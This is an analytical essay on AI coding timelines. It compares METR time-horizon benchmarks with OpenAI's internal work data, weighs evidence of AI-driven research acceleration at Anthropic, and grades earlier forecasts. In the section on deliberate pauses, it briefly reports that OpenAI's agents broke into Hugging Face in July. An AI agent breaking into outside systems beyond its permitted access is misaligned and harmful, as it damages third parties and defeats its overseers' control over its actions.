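He acknowledges that his ratios still don't adjust for how well the human knows the work. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the code, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates assume such an expert, a task that METR would call ten hours long could count as one hour at OpenAI. Correcting for the full factor of ten would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the true correction may be much smaller, but a large part of the gap may come from the two ways of counting human hours.

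The gap also looks smaller at a 50% success rate. METR's logistic formula can be fitted to OpenAI's two October figures by using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths. This gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are too few to establish a curve reliably, so the match with Naam's figure is partly luck. The 50% horizon here is about eight times as long as the 80% horizon, but on METR's tasks it was typically five times as long. At that ratio, nine hours at 80% would correspond to about 44 hours at 50%, which is 20 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes instead of 33 times.

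Success falls more gradually with task length at work than in tests. Agents fail some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as an unclear request, and they still complete a fair number of long ones. The failures on short tasks make an 80% success rate hard to reach, while the successes on long tasks help agents reach 50%. This comparison assumes that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, which is typical. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 50% horizon was nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, and at that ratio the gap between tests and work would be larger at 50% than at 80%.

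None of these gaps would rule out the fast forecasts if they stayed the same size. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each, and Naam makes the same point about factors of 100. Some forecasters have also already allowed for a gap. *AI 2027* explicitly expects tests to be easier than real work, and a forecaster who requires a one-year horizon on tests before AI can replace engineers has built in a large margin. Adding another 20 months to that forecast would count part of the gap twice.

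### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicts.

OpenAI's published success rates suggest that he is right about 80% but that the picture at 50% is quite different. Here is the same calculation for March and October:

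| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On real software work, the length of task that AI completes 50% of the time (the 50% horizon) has grown almost as fast as on METR's tests, but the 80% horizon has hardly grown. The success rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose by an even larger factor on longer ones. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, which lengthens the 50% horizon much more than the 80% one.

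These are rough estimates. The two figures for each month cover tasks of at least two hours, so the 80% horizons depend on extending the curve to much shorter tasks. Researchers may also have changed which short tasks they delegate. If they now ask an agent for a five-minute fix only after failing to find it themselves, the agent gets unusually hard five-minute tasks. Still, Naam used more detailed data and also found slow growth at 80%, so the result doesn't depend only on extending the curve.

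Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work would reach one working month in late 2029 if it doubled every four months, and in 2041 if it doubled every 19 months. Seven months of data from one company can't support either date. But anyone who expects full automation before 2030 has to assume that the 80% horizon at work will start growing much faster than it appears to have grown in 2026, or explain why a company could accept less than 80% reliability.

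A 50% success rate may be good enough for some work, because a company that can easily check results can run an agent several times and keep the version that works. This doesn't work if failures are hard to spot. The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon for replacing engineers, since nobody would be left to notice the failures.

### From more code to better software

In METR's study of AI-written patches, four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed nearly 300 patches as they would review anyone's. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other parts of the code, and others were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions.

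Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review human patches that the projects had already accepted, without telling them which patches were human. They approved only about two-thirds of these, and the figure of about half takes this into account. The agents also had just one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. The study therefore shows that SWE-bench scores overstated how much of the code was ready to use, but it doesn't show that AI was unable to write acceptable code.

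This finding bears more on the level of ability than on how fast it is improving. If maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass, the share they accept rises in proportion to the benchmark score. METR saw signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but considered that result only suggestive.

METR has also tested whether AI makes programmers faster. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Before the trial, they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

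METR's trial is now a poor guide to what AI can do. The developers used models from early 2025, which had time horizons of about an hour, on large projects where their own knowledge gave them an unusual advantage. Their mistaken belief about their own speed is more relevant to current forecasts, because the AI Futures Project relies partly on Anthropic's staff reporting that AI makes them four times as productive. The developers in the trial couldn't tell from experience whether AI was making them faster or slower. A fourfold gain should be easier to notice than a small one, but the trial is a good reason not to treat such reports as measurements.

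METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models. Developers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed developers up, probably by more than these results suggest, because some developers who expected AI to help them stayed out of the study and some participants withheld tasks for the same reason.

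METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, both because of the missing tasks and because many developers run several agents at once. If someone supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks, it isn't clear how much of the hour to count toward each. The change from a 19% slowdown to a probable speed-up in about a year is evidence that AI has improved at real work, but the two studies had different participants and too many problems to be used to estimate a growth rate.

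Writing code faster also doesn't speed up releases by the same amount. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, while the number of releases rose by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. A team also has to decide what to build, review the code, fix what doesn't work and agree that the result is ready. If AI speeds up only the writing, work piles up at the other steps.

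This agrees with what Narayanan and Kapoor expect of a normal technology. It is weaker evidence against an automated coder, because agents that write code could also learn to review and test it. The study measured how much of the extra activity had led to releases so far. A company with better agents, or more experience using them, might turn a much larger share of it into releases.

### Work that calls for judgment

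METR has tried several ways to test work that a program can't simply mark as right or wrong. One uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR estimates that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, though it stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

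METR gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run trying to beat it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. METR calculated that the best model and people would achieve the same improvement on a budget of about $3,300, which pays for about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. AI was better value than people only on smaller budgets.

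That is quite a long horizon for a real project that contributors had already spent nearly two years improving. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could go into the project in principle, but many weren't very original. But unlike most research projects, the speedrun has a clear measure of success, and contributors can find out within minutes whether an idea has worked.

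In one of the judgment tasks from METR's November 2026 update, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR chose tasks relevant to automating AI research, so these failures matter more for the superhuman AI researcher than for an engineer who fixes bugs. An automated coder would still need some of the same judgment, because someone has to decide whether a program does what its users need.

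The models are also improving at this. METR rates the test designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can presumably meet a minimum standard and still be useless to researchers who have better ideas of their own. The ratings suggest that progress isn't limited to work a computer can check, but they can't show whether judgment is improving as fast as coding, because a move from one rating to another can't be converted into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

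## Whether the pace will rise or fall

A fixed gap between tests and real work delays the forecast dates less when time horizons grow faster. Forecasters also disagree about whether progress will speed up, and especially about how much AI will speed up its own development.

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. If this help lets a company finish its next model sooner, and that model helps more than the last one did, the one after it should arrive sooner still. People in the field call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. Few of them doubt that it exists, but they disagree widely about how strong it is.

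### From faster staff to faster progress

Lifland and colleagues, who in November moved their forecasts to 2027, estimate that Anthropic now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment in half the time still has to wait for the chips to run it.

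Suppose that staff and experiments matter equally, so that the speed of research is

$$r=\sqrt{L\times C}$$

where *L* is how much work the staff get done and *C* is the computing power they have for experiments, both compared with some earlier date. If AI makes the staff 1.7 times as productive and the company has no more chips than before, research goes only 1.3 times as fast. For research to go 1.7 times as fast, the staff would have to get 2.9 times as much done.

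Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and more productive staff don't make chips arrive any sooner. If half of all progress comes from better methods and half from more chips, staff who are 1.7 times as productive make overall progress only 1.15 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, methods would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would require staff to be nearly six times as productive. The equal shares are only an illustration, but overall progress speeds up much less than staff productivity unless experiments and chips hardly matter.

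Kwa (2026), giving his own view rather than METR's, applies several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. He finds that coding agents make the company's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one written before 2025.

A 1.7-fold acceleration would cut a seven-month doubling time to about four months. The table applies METR's range of estimates to both the old doubling time and the recent one.

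| Acceleration | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Growth in a year | Doubling time, starting from 4 months | Growth in a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 1.3 | 5.4 months | 4.7-fold | 3.1 months | 15-fold |
| 1.7 | 4.1 months | 7.5-fold | 2.4 months | 34-fold |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 11-fold | 2 months | 64-fold |
| 3 | 2.3 months | 35-fold | 1.3 months | 512-fold |

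The four-month columns are more relevant because METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons were already doubling about every four months. But METR found the acceleration in an index of benchmark scores, not in time horizons. Nobody has shown that horizons now double every two months, and METR's old suite no longer had tasks hard enough to check.

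### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic had trained its models over the years, figures on staff and computing power, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

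The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This applies only to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that AI is improving twice as fast at work that calls for judgment.

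METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the total acceleration is a factor of 2, AI's 80% share is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is close to Lifland and colleagues' 1.7. AI's share would be 1.2 if the total were 1.3, and 2.4 if it were 3.

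The result depends heavily on which models it includes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 before METR added the newest models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

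Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. People using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. But the polls conflict with the index less than they appear to, because under the equal shares assumed above, making staff 12 times as productive would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast.

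Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which could redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details were redacted because they are commercially valuable and could give rivals a "roadmap" for speeding up too. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

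The index and its growth rate are public, so outsiders can debate them. The claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that nothing is about to stop it depend much more on evidence Anthropic redacted. METR says that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports disagreement within METR's team. The 80% is therefore the opinion of well-informed experts, whose analysis no outsider can yet repeat.

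It is still better evidence than a company's account of itself. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed.

Anthropic has said something similar in a document where a false statement could be costly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

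### Other explanations for the acceleration

If AI were doubling the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI should be accelerating too. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the best models on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.17 times, not double, the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the industry's best models since September 2024. Even this ratio may be too high, because OpenAI warns that its models score better on its version of the index than on the original.

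However, the pace could have risen recently without moving the average since August 2025 very much. OpenAI's researchers used agents far less in the first part of that period than they do now. If the index rose at 14 points a year for 11 months and then at 25 for three, the average over the 14 months would still be only about 16.4 points a year. The pace in the last three months would be about 1.8 times the earlier pace, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI's figure is therefore good evidence against a doubled pace over the whole year, but weak evidence against one that began in the summer.

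OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and separately what share of its computing power. The median answers were 40% of staff and 30% of computing power. If the two contribute equally to a team's output, losing that much staff would cut output by 23% and losing that much computing power would cut it by 16%, which would imply that agents make a team 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The questions were hypothetical and the agents have improved since, but the answers suggest a much smaller effect than the Slack polls at Anthropic do.

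Anthropic may also have been catching up with the leaders, and Naam attributes much of its public acceleration to this. If the best models improve by 14 points a year and a company goes from ten points behind to level in that year, it gains 24 points, 1.7 times as many as the leaders, although the leaders are no faster than before. Following is also easier than leading, since a follower already knows what is possible. The estimate that includes other companies' models is lower, at 1.4, which supports this explanation. But a company can catch up only until it is level, so catching up can't explain everything, and it won't be the reason if Anthropic keeps up its pace while it is ahead.

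The third explanation is money. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of it came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports similar doubts from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They object to the lack of public data, or think Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing faster than the abilities of its models. The researchers work for Anthropic's competitors, but the objection is reasonable.

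It doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only an acceleration in *training* compute. A company can also spend more on experiments, staff, data and running agents. Spending on agents makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of money. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. If research went faster as a result, AI did the extra work, but only because OpenAI quadrupled its spending on agents. The speedup would then be due partly to a better model and partly to a bigger budget.

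New methods can speed up progress without any help from AI. The index rose by 6 points a year for models that don't reason before they answer, and the pace rose to 14 points a year when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI found this acceleration in three of its four measures of ability. The fourth measure, which didn't accelerate, came from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. Another new method could have contributed to the acceleration of late 2025.

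Coding forecasts depend less on the size of a steady acceleration than one might expect from the debate about it. In the earlier illustration, the 80% horizon doubles every four months and reaches one working year in May 2029. If it grows 1.7 times as fast from November 2026, it reaches that length in April 2028. If it grows only 1.17 times as fast, as OpenAI's index suggests, it reaches that length in December 2028, eight months later. The forecasts differ much more if the acceleration itself keeps increasing.

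### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Suppose a new model makes a company's research 10% faster, and the better models that follow add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Each round adds half as much as the last, so the total speedup approaches 20%. If each round adds nine-tenths as much as the last, the total approaches 100%. If each round adds at least as much as the last, the pace keeps rising until something else limits it.

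Whether the loop is that strong depends on every step in it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) shows that the strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. If models that are 1% better add 0.8% to the work a company gets done, 1% more work adds 0.5% to research output, and 1% more research output makes models 1% better, the product is 0.4, and each round adds only 40% as much as the last. One weak step can therefore weaken the whole loop, however good AI is at the others.

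Wu's rough calculation with existing data found that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. The paper also warns that AI could get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. In that case, Anthropic's index could rise twice as fast while agents in ordinary software companies kept improving at the old rate.

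In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If that means each round adds only 10% to 20% as much as the one before, the loop increases an initial gain by 11% to 25% in total. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives close to even odds that progress could keep accelerating if a company got no more chips or staff. In his model, this would require AI to become capable of a larger share of research tasks and to do each task with less computing power. Neither improvement can replace the other. An AI that could do every research task would still be of limited use if the company had only enough computing power to run a few copies.

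Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, but that efficiency is borderline. The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, and the companies hold the data that would reduce it.

All three analyses came out before METR's assessment. METR's finding makes a strong loop more plausible, but a weak loop can also produce a faster pace. If AI initially makes progress 50% faster and each further round adds 30% as much as the one before, the pace levels off at about 1.7 times the original. It would rise again only when more chips or better ideas from people improved the models further.

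Cotra says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If the next takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on, the endless series takes 12 months in total. If each takes only 20% less time than the one before, the total is 30 months. If the pace stays at double, every year's worth of progress takes six months and the acceleration doesn't compound. A single estimate of the pace can't distinguish these cases, but further measurements at Anthropic over the next year could, if the company lets METR publish enough of them.

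OpenAI's researchers say an important part of the loop is still human. They credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and AI with helping to carry them out. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training said the same of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. But some working on pretraining, the first and largest stage, had developed ideas for the model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae, one said their idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would stay better at having ideas for long. If people still have to choose what to try, that step will limit the loop, and agents that write code faster won't remove the limit.

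### Chips, power and the next method

METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of them. The 12 months end in autumn 2027, while many of the forecast dates for automating coding are in 2028 or later. New chip factories, data centers and power supplies can take years to build, so a company that runs short of computing power can't quickly get more.

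A shortage of chips would probably slow progress rather than stop it. If staff and experiments matter equally, a company with a fixed number of chips has to get four times as much work from its staff and agents to double the speed of its research. Progress would be slower still if more thinking can't make up for fewer experiments. For example, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, even instant coding could at most double the project's speed.

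Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's concern that computing power will matter more as other bottlenecks disappear, and that hard-to-automate tasks will take up more of its researchers' time. In August, OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher. Its researchers were using Codex more by then, but they also had more computing power, so the record doesn't show the effect of either alone.

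Agents also need chips. The value of the agents that the median OpenAI researcher used rose by 62% from September to October. Six more months of growth at that rate would take it from $2,400 a day to about $43,000. Cheaper models could let the amount of work keep growing for a while, but spending can't keep rising this fast for long. If the recent acceleration depends on this growth in spending, it will fade when the growth does.

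The slowdown predicted in *METR Time Horizons* might not happen if another method took over from reinforcement learning. Data that OpenAI published in late November suggest that pretraining, an older method, may have done so. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz discusses the company's figures for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity is better, and the figures mainly reflect the quality of pretraining.

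By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress in that period came from reasoning and other later stages of training. Perplexity has improved again since GPT-5.3, by a very large amount by GPT-6.2 and further in the next internal model. This counts against the predicted slowdown, since pretraining can improve a model even if further reinforcement learning has become too expensive. But OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured perplexity.

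### Deliberate pauses

Companies or governments could also slow AI down on purpose. A complete pause of three months delays later progress by at most three months, and by less if researchers keep planning and new chips keep arriving. Halving the pace for a year delays it by six months. A slowdown would have to be long or severe, and apply to every leading company, to move forecasts by several years.

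The pauses of 2026 were much smaller than that. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning while it improved security. Anthropic also paused some work during the year. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

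There has been little sign of a slowdown since then. Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, and at the end of October METR still judged the company's pace to be double the old one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. The companies may have been more careful about particular experiments, but so far their public statements in favor of slowing down have been a poor guide to their pace.

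An agreement would need a metric. OpenAI published its perplexity figures partly to provide one, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes that companies will accept common limits. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks a limit based on perplexity would work better than one on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. A company could obey a limit on chips and still improve its models quickly. But perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, including much of its skill at coding.

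Companies also have strong commercial reasons to continue. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, possibly in the largest such sale ever, and a company that pauses alone may lose customers to those that don't. Another serious accident could change this quickly, as the break-in at Hugging Face briefly did at OpenAI. Pausing releases is easier than pausing research. If companies paused only releases, programmers elsewhere would get new coding agents later, but the companies could keep using their unreleased models to build the next ones.

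## How earlier forecasts of coding ability turned out

Nobody can check forecasts for 2028 yet, but many of the people who made them also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines expect. If he is right, forecasts of test results should have been about right or too slow, and forecasts of real-world use too fast. There are examples of both, but several forecasts don't fit.

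### Forecasts that were too slow

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record was then about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the faster recent pace was real.

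Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she withdrew the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, so her median implied only one more doubling in ten months. Even at the old pace of a doubling every seven months, 12 hours would grow to 32 by December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, which would require about three doublings.

Nobody has shown that Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was too low. Opus 4.6's true horizon could have been as short as five hours, and METR's old suite gives no reliable figures above 16 hours. Cotra made a sensible judgment about where the trend was heading, but she had no measured result to compare her forecast with.

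METR's staff had similar expectations. In an informal poll in late 2025, they gave an average 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which implies a median of a little over 20 hours. Only 10 to 12 people answered each question. The record was then 2 hours 42 minutes, so they were predicting almost three doublings in about a year. METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, more than seven months before the deadline. The staff also gave about a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report by the end of 2026, because it was running out of long tasks.

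Experts' forecasts were much less accurate for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

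GPT-5.2 was tested on only 15 problems, however, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than the earlier models had together. The advance is smaller than it looks in percentages, but the experts had still expected it to take five years.

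More recently, the 1.7-fold acceleration surprised the AI Futures Project. Even its fastest August forecast had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

They may judge the model too harshly, because the 1.7 is an estimate and the true figure could be nearer 1.2. Events with a 4% chance also happen one time in 25, so a single surprise is limited evidence that a model is bad.

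### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was too optimistic about AI progress in early 2025 and too pessimistic a few months later. He first thought companies might expand reinforcement learning so quickly that the 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years.

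The next few models beat his expectations, and in 2026 he raised the probability to just under 30%. He also said he had been wrong to expect AI's horizon to be only about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. Redwood Research now puts the ratio at around 20. On the easily checked tasks, an agent can write its own tests and correct its work until it passes, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result.

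It is less clear that he was wrong about the doubling time. METR later retested GPT-5 and measured a horizon of 214 minutes. If that doubled every 170 days, it would reach about seven and a half hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but seven and a half is well within that estimate's margin of error.

Shortly before GPT-5's release, Greenblatt also predicted that its horizon would be 2 hours 45 minutes. That was higher than METR's first measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes, but lower than the 3 hours 34 minutes from a retest of the same model.

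### Amodei's 90%

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He also expected programmers to keep deciding what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as applying to all code produced, which is the natural reading.

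On that reading he was clearly wrong. Even Google, an early adopter, put the share of its code written by AI at 50% that autumn. In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

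In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Greenblatt disputed even the narrower claim. He estimated, partly from conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI wrote about half of the code the company merged and that its share reached 90% on only a minority of teams. Counting single-use scripts might have brought the company's share close to 90%, but people don't usually count them. He was more troubled by Amodei's failure to admit the error plainly than by the error itself.

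Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic would reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after Amodei's forecast. In May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, the company reported a share above 80%. Amodei was therefore probably wrong about the timing by at least a factor of two, even for his own company, but he was right that the share would rise extremely fast.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded the numerical predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. An author later told the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further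 ahead of the prediction.

The authors had also expected AI to speed up research more than it did, mostly because they overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025. One of them explained in a comment that METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

The overall grade depends on how the authors combine the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. The grade for time horizons depends on the baseline. Actual progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. By August 2026, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they thought actual progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

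The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would arrive between May and December 2027. These dates assume that everything moves at one steady pace, but the individual grades show that it didn't in 2025.

Some predictions from outside the group missed by more. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and rates it mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet that by the end of 2025 his company would have an AI that could prove theorems as well as he could, which he treated as equivalent to coding as well as he does, but it didn't. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did,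 but if the proof from 2026 holds up, he was wrong by less than a year.

### Whether tests and use differ

These examples can't establish a pattern, because people choose which forecasts to revisit. Cotra wrote her retraction because a new model had surprised her, and people checked Amodei's claim because it was bold. A forecast that turns out about right is much less likely to get an article. A fairer test would use questions that were set in advance and scored regardless of the outcome.

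The AI Digest ran such a test around the start of 2025, when 421 people answered its questions about the end of the year. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
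| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

Patel's summary doesn't fit these results very well. The forecasters were about right or too cautious on four of the five benchmarks, but too optimistic on the one closest to everyday software work. They also underestimated revenue, one of the best available measures of whether customers find AI useful, by almost half.

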